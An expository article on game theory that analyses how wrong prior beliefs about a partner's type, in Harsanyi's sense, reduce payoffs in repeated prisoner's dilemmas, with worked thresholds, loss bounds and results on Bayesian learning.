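# Mistaken beliefs about other agents' types and what they cost in cooperation

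## Types, prior beliefs and expected payoffs

An agent that could gain by cooperating with another often has to choose before it knows how the other will respond. For example, a supplier may ship goods to a customer it has never dealt with. Game theorists say that such an agent doesn't know the other's *type*, meaning everything about the other that determines how it will behave. Here a type is usually a strategy for the whole interaction. The agent starts with a *type set*, which is the list of types it considers possible, and a *prior*, which is the probability it gives each type before seeing any action. If the prior is badly off, or the type set omits the partner's actual type, the agent miscalculates what it will earn by cooperating or refusing, and it may choose the worse option.

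### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model for this kind of choice is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave them the name and the story of two prisoners. Each of two players either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and the partner's mirror them.

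| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Any four payoffs in the same order produce the same conflict. Theorists often add the condition that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. These payoffs meet it because the average of 5 and 0 is less than 3.

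In a single round, an agent's beliefs about its partner don't change its best move. Suppose the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability $q$, whatever the agent does. Its expected payoff is $3q$ from cooperating and $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$ from defecting. Defecting is better by $1 + q$, which is positive for every $q$.

A *supergame* is one complete repeated game between the same two players. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability $\delta$, called the continuation probability, so the expected number of rounds is $1/(1-\delta)$. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and a payoff of 3 in every round gives an expected total of 30.

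A strategy for a supergame specifies what to do after every possible course of play. This literature mostly uses a few simple ones. *Tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Suspicious tit for tat* defects first and then does the same. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever. An *unconditional defector* always defects. Tit for tat and grim trigger are both *reciprocators*, partners that cooperate if the agent cooperates with them.

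Against these partners the best choice depends on which one the agent has met. Take a continuation probability of 0.9. An agent that always cooperates with grim trigger expects 30, while one that always defects collects 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 14. Against an unconditional defector the ranking flips: cooperating throughout earns nothing and defecting throughout earns 10. The shadow of later rounds has to be long enough for this. With grim trigger, steady cooperation beats steady defection when

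$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} > 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta > 1/2$.

### Harsanyi's lottery over types

The idea of treating an unknown player as a random draw from a set of types goes back to Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Game theory then dealt almost entirely with players who know the full rules of the game, including each other's payoffs. Harsanyi considered this a major deficiency because people in economic, political and military conflicts often lack that knowledge. He thought an infinite regress had held the theory back. If two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes. Modeling this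 directly requires a probability distribution over costs, then a distribution over those distributions, and so on without end.

Harsanyi replaced the original game with one that begins with a lottery. Chance draws each firm from a hypothetical population of firms that differ in their costs, their financial resources and their information about the competitor. Each possible combination of these attributes is a type. A firm learns its own type but not its competitor's, and both firms know the probabilities that govern the draw, which Harsanyi called the *basic probability distribution*. This single distribution replaces the infinite tower of beliefs about beliefs. The firms are then like card players who know the deck but cannot see each other's hands, a kind of uncertainty that game theorists already knew how to analyze.

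Harsanyi's types combine a player's payoffs and beliefs. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), a study of artificial agents that have to work with strangers, uses the term in the behavioural sense adopted here. In this sense, a type is a complete behaviour, which can be pictured as a black-box program that takes the history of play and outputs a probability for each possible next action. Tit for tat is one such program.

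The new game, with its lottery, is equivalent to the old one only if each player's own probabilities agree numerically with those that follow from the basic distribution. So the players have to know the true odds before they have met anybody, even though an agent new to a population has had no chance to count the types in it. Albrecht and colleagues, citing a conversation with the economist Reinhard Selten, report that this requirement was the centre of the early controversy.

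A second objection goes deeper, because in many real situations nobody drew the players from anything. They simply exist, with the information they have. Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) argues that if the model is only a way of writing down what players believe about each other's beliefs, then the stage before they receive their private information is meaningless, and so is any assumption about the beliefs they held at that stage. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, took this criticism seriously enough to look for a restatement that does without such a stage. There is also the question that Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, put to his fellow economists. They let every person have their own utilities, and the standard theory of choice derives probabilities person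 by person in just the same way, so why did they not let people have their own probabilities too? (Priors that differ between players come up again where both sides misjudge each other.)

Harsanyi had partial answers. He described the lottery as a schematic picture of the social process that brought the players together, as seen by an outsider who has exactly the information that all the players share. He allowed that players' beliefs might not fit a single distribution, but held in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* that analysts should assume they do unless there is special reason not to. The assumption has remained in use because it is convenient. Kojevnikov and Song (2025) observe in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* that most work on whether such games have an equilibrium still starts from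 a common prior.

To study mistaken beliefs, we can keep Harsanyi's types and drop the requirement that anyone knows the true odds. Very little else has to change, because Harsanyi postulated that a player uses subjective probabilities exactly as it would use known objective ones with the same values. An agent with a false prior therefore makes the same choices as it would if the prior were true, and only its earnings differ.

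### Updating on what the partner does

Once play begins, the agent can revise its prior by Bayes' rule. Write $P(\theta)$ for the prior probability of type $\theta$, and $L(h \mid \theta)$ for the probability that a partner of that type would have acted as the partner did in the observed history $h$. The revised probability, the *posterior*, is

$$\Pr(\theta \mid h) = \frac{L(h \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} L(h \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

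Each type's updated probability is its prior multiplied by how well that type predicted the partner's actions, divided by the total across all types so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose an agent considers three types possible, with the priors below. It cooperates in the first round and its partner defects.

| Type | Prior | Probability of an opening defection | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
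| Tit for tat | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Unconditional defector | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Tit for tat never opens with a defection, so it is ruled out. The other two types were equally likely to make that move, so the odds between them remain two to three. The second round will distinguish them, because suspicious tit for tat will copy the agent's opening cooperation, while the unconditional defector will defect again.

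The agent then needs to know what each of its options is worth. Let $u(a, \theta)$ be the payoff that action $a$ earns against type $\theta$, where in a supergame an "action" is a plan for all the remaining rounds. The *believed payoff* of $a$ is the average over types, with the agent's own probabilities as weights:

$$B(a) = \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid h)\,u(a, \theta).$$

We now set the continuation probability in the example to 0.9 and count payoffs from the second round on. One plan is to defect from now on. Against suspicious tit for tat, this earns 5 in the second round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14. Against the unconditional defector, it earns 10. The believed payoff is $0.4 \times 14 + 0.6 \times 10 = 11.6$. Another plan is to cooperate once more and copy the partner after that. This earns 30 against suspicious tit for tat. Against the unconditional defector, it earns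 nothing in the second round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 9. The believed payoff is $0.4 \times 30 + 0.6 \times 9 = 17.4$. So, given its beliefs, the agent does better to give the partner another chance, even though it thinks the partner is probably an unconditional defector. Cooperating once more loses only 1 against a defector, and it starts a long run of 3s against suspicious tit for tat.

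Albrecht and colleagues build a general algorithm on the same two formulas. It works through the tree of possible futures, weights each branch by the current beliefs and the types' predictions, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

### Wrong weights and missing types

Beliefs of this form can be wrong in two ways. The type set may include the partner's true type while the agent assigns the wrong probabilities, for instance by giving reciprocators a probability of 0.1 when they make up most of the population. Or the set may omit the true type, in which case no assignment of probabilities can be right.

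The example above shows the difference between giving the true type too low a prior and leaving it out. If the partner is suspicious tit for tat, an agent that gave this type a prior of only 0.01 will still identify it after the second round, because an unconditional defector would not have cooperated then. An agent that listed only tit for tat and the unconditional defector will be certain after the opening defection that it faces an unconditional defector, the only candidate left. When the partner then cooperates, every type on the list has a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the agent has no posterior. Giving a type a prior of exactly zero has the same effect as leaving it out, because multiplication can never raise it.

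Missing types are hard to avoid in practice. A repeated game has infinitely many possible strategies, and Albrecht and colleagues present the approach as a way of reducing that space to a few points. An expert may write the list of types by hand, or a program may generate it from the description of the problem or extract it from records of past behaviour. None of these methods guarantees that the list includes the next partner's type. Still, a missing type does no harm if a listed type makes the same predictions in every situation that play reaches.

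### What a belief is wrong about

A prior can be judged against the agent's actual partner or against the population that partners come from, and the two standards can give different results. Suppose 70 percent of a population plays tit for tat and 30 percent defects unconditionally, and an agent holds exactly those probabilities as its prior. If it meets a defector, it gave a probability of 0.7 to something false about this partner, but that was bad luck, because its prior was correct about the population.

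Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1996) use the population standard in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, where a prior is correct if it equals the distribution from which types are drawn. In their basic model, chance draws new types every period from a fixed distribution that the players do not know. They also consider types that chance draws once and that then stay fixed, as is common in laboratory experiments. Albrecht and colleagues cover both cases by defining beliefs as correct if they give the true types their true probabilities. If a partner's type never changes, that type has a probability of one. By this definition, even a sensible prior about a single fixed partner starts out incorrect, and the question is whether it improves. Harsanyi's remark that one can regard subjective probabilities as personal estimates of unknown frequencies fits either reading.

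### Misestimate and loss

Let $f(\theta)$ be the true frequency of each type, including any type the agent never thought of. The *actual payoff* of an action is what it earns on average against the partners that really exist:

$$A(a) = \sum_{\theta} f(\theta)\,u(a, \theta).$$

Let $\hat{a}$ be the action the agent chooses, the one with the highest believed payoff. Two quantities then describe its error:

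$$\text{misestimate} = B(\hat{a}) - A(\hat{a}), \qquad \text{loss} = \max_a A(a) - A(\hat{a}).$$

The misestimate is the payoff the agent expected from its choice minus the payoff that choice earns on average. It is positive if the agent was too optimistic and negative if it was too pessimistic. The loss is how much more the agent would have earned on average by making the best choice, so it is never negative. The best choice is the one an agent would make if it knew the true frequencies of types but not each partner's type, so bad luck does not count as a loss.

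Either the misestimate or the loss can be large while the other is zero. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that thinks 80 percent of partners cooperate, when only 20 percent do, defects and expects $1 + 4 \times 0.8 = 4.2$, but earns 1.8 on average. The misestimate is 2.4, but the loss is zero because defecting was the best move anyway. In a supergame with a continuation probability of 0.9, an agent that is sure it faces an unconditional defector defects throughout and expects a total of 10. Its partner actually plays suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies the agent's previous move, so the agent earns the 10 it expected. Had it cooperated from the start, it would have received 0 in the first round and 3 in every later round, for an expected total of 27. The misestimate is zero and the loss is 17, and nothing the agent sees during play contradicts its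 belief.

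## How a wrong prior turns into a lost payoff

A false belief about a partner lowers an agent's payoff only when it changes what the agent does. The following example shows when that happens and how large the loss is. An agent plays a supergame with a continuation probability of 0.9, and its partner is either a grim-trigger reciprocator or an unconditional defector.

The agent has two plans. *Conditional cooperation* means cooperating in the first round and for as long as the partner does, then defecting for good once the partner has defected. *Constant defection* means defecting in every round. The expected totals are:

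| | Against grim trigger | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

### The belief at which cooperation starts to pay

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to facing a reciprocator. The believed payoff of conditional cooperation is $30p + 9(1-p) = 9 + 21p$, and that of constant defection is $14p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 4p$. Cooperating is better when

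$$9 + 21p > 10 + 4p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{17} \approx 5.9\%.$$

The threshold is this low because failing to cooperate with a reciprocator loses much more than offering cooperation to a defector. The offer loses 1 against a defector, and only once, but gains 16 against a reciprocator. In general, if the offer loses $c$ against a defector and gains $b$ against a reciprocator, the threshold is $c/(b+c)$. A longer game raises $b$ without changing $c$. With a continuation probability of 0.75, $b$ is only 4 and the threshold is 1/5. With 0.99, the threshold is 1/197.

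Economists who study repeated games in the laboratory use the same calculation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, rescale payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Two numbers then describe the rest of the game: $g$, the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and $\ell$, the loss from cooperating with a defector. The threshold becomes

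$$p^* = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\ell}{1-(1-\delta)(1+g-\ell)}.$$

The payoffs used here give $g = 1$ and $\ell = 0.5$, so $p^* = 0.05/0.85 = 1/17$, as before.

Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, derive the same critical belief and interpret it as a measure of how risky it is to attempt cooperation. They also extend it to groups in which cooperation succeeds only if everyone cooperates. The probability that *all* the others reciprocate must then exceed the threshold, so an agent who thinks they choose independently needs more confidence in each one. In one of their games, the critical belief about each partner is 0.33 with one partner and 0.69 with three.

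### Excess distrust and excess trust

Now take two agents whose beliefs are equally far from the truth, in opposite directions.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Believed share of reciprocators | 4% | 50% |
| True share of reciprocators | 50% | 4% |
| Choice | Constant defection | Conditional cooperation |
| Believed payoff | 10.16 | 19.5 |
| Actual payoff | 12 | 9.84 |
| Actual payoff of the best choice | 19.5 | 10.16 |
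| Misestimate | −1.84 | 9.66 |
| Loss | 7.5 | 0.32 |

The optimist's error about its earnings is more than five times the pessimist's, but its loss is less than a twentieth of the pessimist's. The size of the error is therefore a poor predictor of the loss.

The size of the error in an agent's prior is a poor guide to the lost payoff, because the agent's choice depends only on which side of the threshold its belief falls. Suppose that half of all partners reciprocate. An agent that believes 6 percent do is wrong by 44 percentage points, but it still cooperates, as it would if it knew the truth. It expects 10.26, earns 19.5 and loses nothing. If it believes 5 percent, an error of 45 points, it defects and loses 7.5.

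Once the belief is on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss is 17 times the distance from the threshold to the true probability of meeting a cooperator, however far off the belief is. If the true probability is 50 percent, an agent certain of meeting a defector loses 7.5, the same as one that puts the chance of a cooperator at 5 percent. The threshold is 1/17, so the true probability can be at most 1/17 below it but up to 16/17 above it. Too much trust therefore loses at most 1 in this game, while too much distrust can lose up to 16.

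Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, arrange such numbers in a matrix. Each entry is what an agent loses if it plans against one type and meets another. In our example, planning against a defector and meeting grim trigger loses 16, while the opposite mistake loses 1. One of their methods chooses the prior that minimises the worst expected loss. For simplicity, it assumes that the agent draws one type at random from the prior and plans against that type. In our example, it gives grim trigger a probability of 16/17, and the expected loss is then 16/17 whichever type the partner turns out to be. The probability is high because wrongly expecting grim trigger loses less than wrongly expecting a defector, so it isn't an estimate of how common grim trigger is.

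The pessimist also has less reason to notice its mistake, because it expected 10.16 and earns 12 on average. An agent that re-examines its beliefs only after disappointing results will keep these ones. The optimist has lost almost nothing but gets far less than it expected. The pessimist does still see evidence against its beliefs, since half of its partners open with cooperation when it expected 4 percent to. Later sections cover statistical tests of a partner's moves, which can detect a discrepancy that payoffs hide, and data on trust and income, which bear on whether distrust really hurts people in this way.

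Mistakes about how long a relationship will last are similarly lopsided. *Super-additive cooperation* sets out a hypothesis about why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. According to this hypothesis, people in small ancestral groups lost a lot by behaving badly towards someone they did meet again and little by behaving well towards someone they didn't, so natural selection favoured risking the smaller loss. With the payoffs used here, a player who cooperates in a game that turns out to last a single round loses 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whereas a player who treats a lasting game with grim trigger as a single encounter loses 16.

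### When being exploited is expensive

None of this makes distrust the costlier error in general. Suppose that an agent who cooperates with a defector gets −20 for that round instead of 0. This could be a supplier who ships the goods and is never paid. Conditional cooperation against a defector now earns $-20 + 9 = -11$, and the other three totals stay the same. Cooperating is better when

$$30p - 11(1-p) > 14p + 10(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{21}{37} \approx 56.8\%.$$

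Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula, with $\ell = 10.5$, gives the same fraction. An offer of cooperation now risks 21 to gain 16.

The earlier optimist, who put the share at 50 percent, would defect in this game, and would be right to if the true share were 4 percent. To compare two wrong choices, we need a more trusting optimist. An agent that believes 60 percent when the truth is 4 percent cooperates. It expects 13.6 but earns −9.36, which is 19.52 less than it would have earned by defecting. An agent that believes 4 percent when the truth is 60 percent defects. It expects 10.16 and earns 12.4, which is 1.2 less than it would have earned by cooperating. In this game, excess trust causes the larger loss. That error is also easier to notice, because the optimist earns almost 23 less than it expected.

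The exploitation payoff can even determine whether expecting a partner to cooperate makes an agent more or less willing to cooperate. In a single round, no belief about the partner can make cooperation the better move for an agent that counts only its own payoff. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies players who also put some weight on the other's payoff, and whose beliefs about each other's altruism may be wrong. Suppose an agent values its partner's payoff half as much as its own. With an exploitation payoff of −20, cooperating with a cooperator beats defecting by 9.5, and cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting by 19. The agent therefore cooperates only if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above two thirds. With an exploitation payoff of 0, the same agent cooperates only if that probability is *below* two thirds. Defecting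 on a cooperator is then slightly better for it, but cooperating with a defector is better than defecting because it gives the partner 5 and reduces the agent's own payoff only a little.

Under Hashidate's general condition, greater confidence in the partner favours cooperation if fear is larger than temptation. Fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and temptation is what it gains by defecting on a cooperator, both in the original payoffs. Temptation is 2 in both games here, but fear is 21 in one and 1 in the other, so only the game with fear of 21 meets the condition.

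Hashidate also considers players who doubt their own probabilities and so give more weight to the worse outcome. Below a critical level of confidence, such a player defects even though its belief, taken at face value, supports cooperation. An agent can therefore lose payoff through distrust even when its belief is correct. In the supergame with a threshold of 56.8 percent, a player with a correct belief of 60 percent would need only a little doubt of this kind to defect.

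### A limit on the loss

There is a general ceiling on what a wrong prior can cost. It uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of types. Between a 4 percent and a 50 percent share of reciprocators, the distance is 0.46. Let $R$ be the payoff range, meaning the most that the choice of plan can matter against any single type. In the original game $R$ is 16, the gap between 30 and 14. For an agent that makes one choice and maximises its believed payoff,

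$$\text{loss} \le 2 \times R \times \text{total variation distance}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $d(\theta)$ be how much more the truly best plan earns against type $\theta$ than the plan the agent chose. The loss is the average of $d$ under the true frequencies $f$. Under the agent's own probabilities $P$ that average can't be positive, or the agent would have chosen the other plan. So

$$\text{loss} = \sum_\theta f(\theta)\,d(\theta) \le \sum_\theta \big(f(\theta) - P(\theta)\big)\,d(\theta).$$

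Every $d(\theta)$ lies between $-R$ and $R$, so moving probability from one type to another raises the average of $d$ by at most $2R$ per unit moved. Changing $P$ into $f$ moves an amount of probability equal to the total variation distance between them, so the average rises by at most $2R$ times that distance.

The bound is $2 \times 16 \times 0.46 = 14.72$ for both the pessimist and the optimist, although the pessimist loses 7.5 and the optimist only 0.32. The distance is the same in both directions and does not depend on where the threshold lies. Knowing more about the game tightens the bound. In our example, $d$ runs from −1 to 16 for the pessimist, a spread of 17, which gives a bound of $17 \times 0.46 = 7.82$, close to the actual loss of 7.5.

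The bound is most useful when the agent's errors are small. An agent whose probabilities are within 0.01 of the truth can't lose more than 0.32 here. The bound also covers missing types, because their share of the population counts towards the distance. If a tenth of partners use a strategy that isn't on the agent's list, the distance is at least 0.1, however well the agent weighs the types it lists.

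Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a similar bound for agents that make repeated decisions. Their main example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts as if it were true, and updates on the result. Over $H$ rounds, the wrong prior changes the expected total payoff by at most $2H^2$ times the total variation distance times the payoff range of one round. With $H = 1$, this has the same form as the bound above.

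The bound grows with the square of the number of rounds, $H$, because a wrong prior can change the action in any round, and one changed action can affect everything the agent earns afterwards. The paper also gives priors for which the loss does grow this fast, so in the worst case the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The result is first proved for problems in which the agent's actions don't alter its surroundings, then extended to problems in which they do, such as cooperation with a partner who reacts.

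Not every method has this protection. Simchowitz and colleagues describe an algorithm that always picks a certain action if its prior gives that action any chance of being the best. A tiny change in the prior can switch this algorithm's behaviour and greatly reduce its payoff. An agent that maximises the payoff it expects also switches abruptly, but it does so at the threshold where the two plans are worth the same, so a small error there makes little difference to a single choice.

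### Repairable, irreparable and invisible errors

So far the pessimist has committed itself to defecting throughout, but in practice it could change course after seeing its partner's first move. Even quick learning doesn't always undo the damage, though. In experiments by Albrecht and colleagues, the learning agent often identified its partner's type within three to five rounds, yet its prior still affected its payoffs long afterwards. They attribute this to the opening moves, because different priors led to different first actions, and the partner's reactions to those actions changed how the rest of the game went.

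How much an agent loses by defecting in the first round depends on its partner. The table shows the case where the agent plays optimally after that, with the exploitation payoff back at 0.

| Partner | Partner's first move | Best total after opening with defection | Best total from the start | Cost of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Cooperates | 29.3 | 30 | 0.7 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates | 14 | 30 | 16 |
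| Suspicious tit for tat | Defects | 25.3 | 27 | 1.7 |

If the partner plays tit for tat, the agent can correct its error. The partner cooperates in the first round, which an unconditional defector would never do, and the agent gets 5 by defecting. If the agent then switches to cooperation, it gets 0 in the second round, because the partner copies its earlier defection, and 3 in every round after that.

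The same opening move reveals grim trigger, but by then the agent's defection has ended cooperation for good, and the agent can get at most 1 per round. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) warns of the same danger when agents deliberately try actions to learn about others. Such actions may change the other agents' behaviour in unintended ways, and the agent doesn't know beforehand how much payoff it will lose in the long run.

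After the first round, the agent can't tell tit for tat from grim trigger, since both have cooperated once. It has to offer cooperation to find out whether its partner forgives. An agent whose type set contains only grim trigger and the unconditional defector never makes that offer. It takes the partner's initial cooperation as proof that the partner is grim trigger, correctly calculates that grim trigger never forgives, and keeps defecting. If the partner is actually tit for tat, leaving that type out of the set increases the agent's loss from 0.7 to 16.

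*Why humans might help strangers* discusses computer simulations by Delton and colleagues in which mistaking a repeated interaction for a one-off lost more payoff than the reverse mistake. The article attributes this to tit for tat's unforgiving nature. But tit for tat is unforgiving only towards an agent that doesn't follow with its own offer to cooperate, so an opening defection loses little payoff if the agent makes that offer.

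Against suspicious tit for tat, only an agent that tries cooperating at some point can earn the 25.3 in the table. A pessimist that never tries cannot see its error, because its partner defects for as long as the pessimist does and every prediction comes true, as described at the end of the previous section. The pessimist loses 17 as a result.

### A two-round test

This agent learns nothing by waiting. Both types are certain to defect as long as it defects, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. The agent can learn more only by cooperating, and one round of that isn't enough if it wants to settle into cooperation, because suspicious tit for tat responds one round later and the agent has to choose its second move before it sees the response.

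Suppose the agent cooperates twice. If the partner cooperates in the second of these rounds, the agent goes on cooperating. If not, it returns to constant defection. Counting from the first round of the test:

| | Suspicious tit for tat | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate twice, then decide | 27 | 8.1 |
| Keep defecting | 10 | 10 |

Against a defector, the agent gives up 1 in each of the two rounds, and because the second takes place only with a probability of 0.9, the expected cost is 1.9. If $p$ is the probability of suspicious tit for tat, the test is worth making when

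$$27p + 8.1(1-p) > 10, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1.9}{18.9} \approx 10\%.$$

A pessimist that gives this type a probability of 4 percent expects 8.86 from the test and 10 from defecting, so it declines the test. That choice is correct given its beliefs, and because its probability never changes, it declines in every later round too. The same calculation applies to an agent that has defected on a friendly partner and is unsure whether that partner was playing tit for tat or grim trigger. Trying to make peace is worthwhile if the agent gives tit for tat a probability above about 10 percent.

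In theory, the agent can lose less on the test by cooperating once, then defecting in the next round while it watches for an answer. If the partner cooperates, the agent cooperates again and keeps doing so. This earns 26.37 against suspicious tit for tat and 9 against a defector, so the threshold falls to about 5.8 percent. But the agent defects in the round when the partner first cooperates, and it recovers only because suspicious tit for tat responds to the second offer just as it did to the first. Against a partner that never cooperated again after that defection, this probe would do much worse than the two-round test.

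The harder it is to get a partner to cooperate, the more confident an agent must be that the partner will reciprocate before it is worth trying. If a partner cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row, the agent has to cooperate for three rounds to find out, and the threshold rises to about 16 percent. If the partner requires three such moves, the threshold is about 22 percent. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* reports a comparable difficulty for AIξ, a Bayesian planning agent. Defecting already gave the agent a fairly high payoff, so it had little reason to explore. With a search tree of depth 9, it learned to cooperate with "2-tit for tat", a stricter variant of tit for tat, but not with the even stricter "3-tit for tat". A version of the agent with a moving planning horizon failed even with 2-tit for tat.

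When being exploited gives a payoff of $-20$, the test isn't worthwhile under any prior. Even an agent that knew its partner played suspicious tit for tat would get $-20 + 27 = 7$ by winning it over, compared with 10 by leaving things as they are.

### What a two-type model leaves out

Real populations include more than grim trigger players and unconditional defectors. Dal Bó and Fréchette collect estimates from several laboratory experiments, including one of their own in which participants chose strategies for a prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.9. Tit for tat was the most common strategy, at 39 percent, followed by grim trigger at 17, unconditional defection at 14 and suspicious tit for tat at 7. Unconditional cooperation made up 2 percent, and other strategies the remaining 21.

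With more types, "conditional cooperation" can refer to several plans. Tit for tat and grim trigger earn the same against grim trigger or an unconditional defector, but not against suspicious tit for tat, which opens with a defection. An agent playing grim trigger responds by defecting permanently and earns 12.6. An agent playing tit for tat alternates defections with its partner and earns 23.7, while one that ignores the first defection and keeps cooperating earns 27. The two-type model can't show the value of ignoring a first defection because neither of its types rewards it.

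Unconditional cooperators raise the threshold, because constant defection earns 50 against them and cooperation only 30. If they make up a share $c$ of the population, the share of reciprocators has to exceed $(1 + 19c)/17$ before cooperating pays. With 2 percent unconditional cooperators, the threshold rises from 5.9 to about 8 percent. With 24 percent, the highest estimate in Dal Bó and Fréchette's collection, it is about 33 percent. An agent can be right about the share of reciprocators and still choose wrongly if it mistakes unconditional cooperators for defectors.

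Even so, the simple model often ranks the plans correctly. With the five named strategies in the shares above and the payoffs used here, an agent that plays tit for tat averages 25.7, and one that always defects averages 13.8. Tit for tat would still do better even if the shares were considerably wrong, although players facing different payoffs might also have chosen different strategies.

A short list of types can also distort an agent's or researcher's estimates of each type's share from observed play. Dal Bó and Fréchette warn that if the list omits a popular strategy, the estimates will assign most of its share to the closest listed strategy. An agent that knows only our two types would count every tit-for-tat player who opens with cooperation as grim trigger. It would be about right on how many partners reciprocate but would conclude that none forgive.

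## When experience corrects a wrong belief about a partner, and when it does not

An agent that plays many rounds with the same partner keeps receiving evidence about it, which can correct a wrong prior. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the central theorem about when Bayesian updating makes this correction. Their players hold beliefs about each other's strategies in an infinitely repeated game, update them by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoffs. If the beliefs meet one condition, the players' predictions of future play become accurate in the long run.

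The condition, called absolute continuity, is that a player gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. An event can be a whole infinite course of play, such as the partner cooperating in every round. The survey *Belief Learning* describes a simple way to meet the condition, which is to give the partner's actual strategy some positive probability, however small. With this "grain of truth", as Kalai and Lehrer call it, the player meets the condition even if the rest of its prior is wrong.

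An agent can be very open-minded and still fail the condition. Suppose it thinks that its partner cooperates at some fixed rate, and that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. It then gives $t$ cooperative moves in a row a probability of $1/(t+1)$. This shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so the agent gives zero probability to a partner that never defects. Yet if it meets such a partner, after $t$ rounds it forecasts cooperation in the next round with probability $(t+1)/(t+2)$, which approaches certainty. So the condition is sufficient for good short-range forecasts but not necessary. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out how demanding the condition is. A prior that covers every strategy but gives each one zero probability can fail it when players don't randomise.

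Albrecht and colleagues extend the theorem to games in which the surroundings change as the players act. They assume that the partner's type is fixed, that the agent's list of types includes it, and that the agent gives every listed type a positive prior. Under these assumptions, for any margin of error, there is a round after which the agent's probability for every possible continuation of the game is within that margin of the true probability. The proof treats the changing surroundings as an extra player whose moves are the changes, so that Kalai and Lehrer's result applies.

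A short calculation shows why the errors have to die out. Let $w$ be the prior probability of the true type. The agent's probability for any course of play is then at least $w$ times the true probability, so the ratio of true to believed probability can never exceed $1/w$. That ratio is a product with one factor per round, and each wrong forecast raises its expected logarithm. The total amount of error is therefore limited. If the partner has two actions, and $e_t$ is the error in the agent's forecast of cooperation in round $t$, then

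$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t e_t^2\Big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{w}.$$

With a prior of 1 percent on the true type, the right-hand side is 2.3. The agent can then expect at most about nine rounds in which its forecast is off by more than 50 percentage points, however long the game lasts. With a prior of one in a million, the limit is about 28 rounds.

### How many rounds correction takes

Correction is often faster than those limits. Take two types that differ in how often they cooperate while the agent cooperates: one does so in 90 percent of rounds and the other in 30 percent. Every cooperative move multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by $0.9/0.3 = 3$, and every defection divides them by $0.7/0.1 = 7$. If the partner really is the 90 percent type, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

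$$D = 0.9 \ln 3 - 0.1 \ln 7 \approx 0.79$$

per round. Statisticians call $D$ the relative entropy between the two types' predictions. An agent with a prior of $p$ on the true type reaches even odds after about $\ln\frac{1-p}{p} \big/ D$ rounds.

| Prior on the true type | True type cooperates 90% of the time | True type cooperates 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8 rounds | 4.5 rounds |
| One in a million | 17.4 rounds | 13.4 rounds |
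| Zero | Never | Never |

These figures are averages. With a prior of 1 percent on the 90 percent type, five cooperative moves in a row are enough to reach even odds, and the partner cooperates five times in a row 59 percent of the time. A single defection along the way delays even odds to the seventh round.

Making the prior ten times smaller adds only about three rounds, so an extreme prior does less harm than one might expect, provided it isn't zero. The similarity of the types matters much more. If the true type cooperates 60 percent of the time and the alternative 50 percent, an agent that starts at 1 percent needs about 228 rounds to reach even odds. But an agent may not need even odds to cooperate. If cooperation is worthwhile at a probability of 1/17, as in the main example of the previous section, an agent that starts at 1 percent reaches that probability after two or three rounds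 against the 90 percent type.

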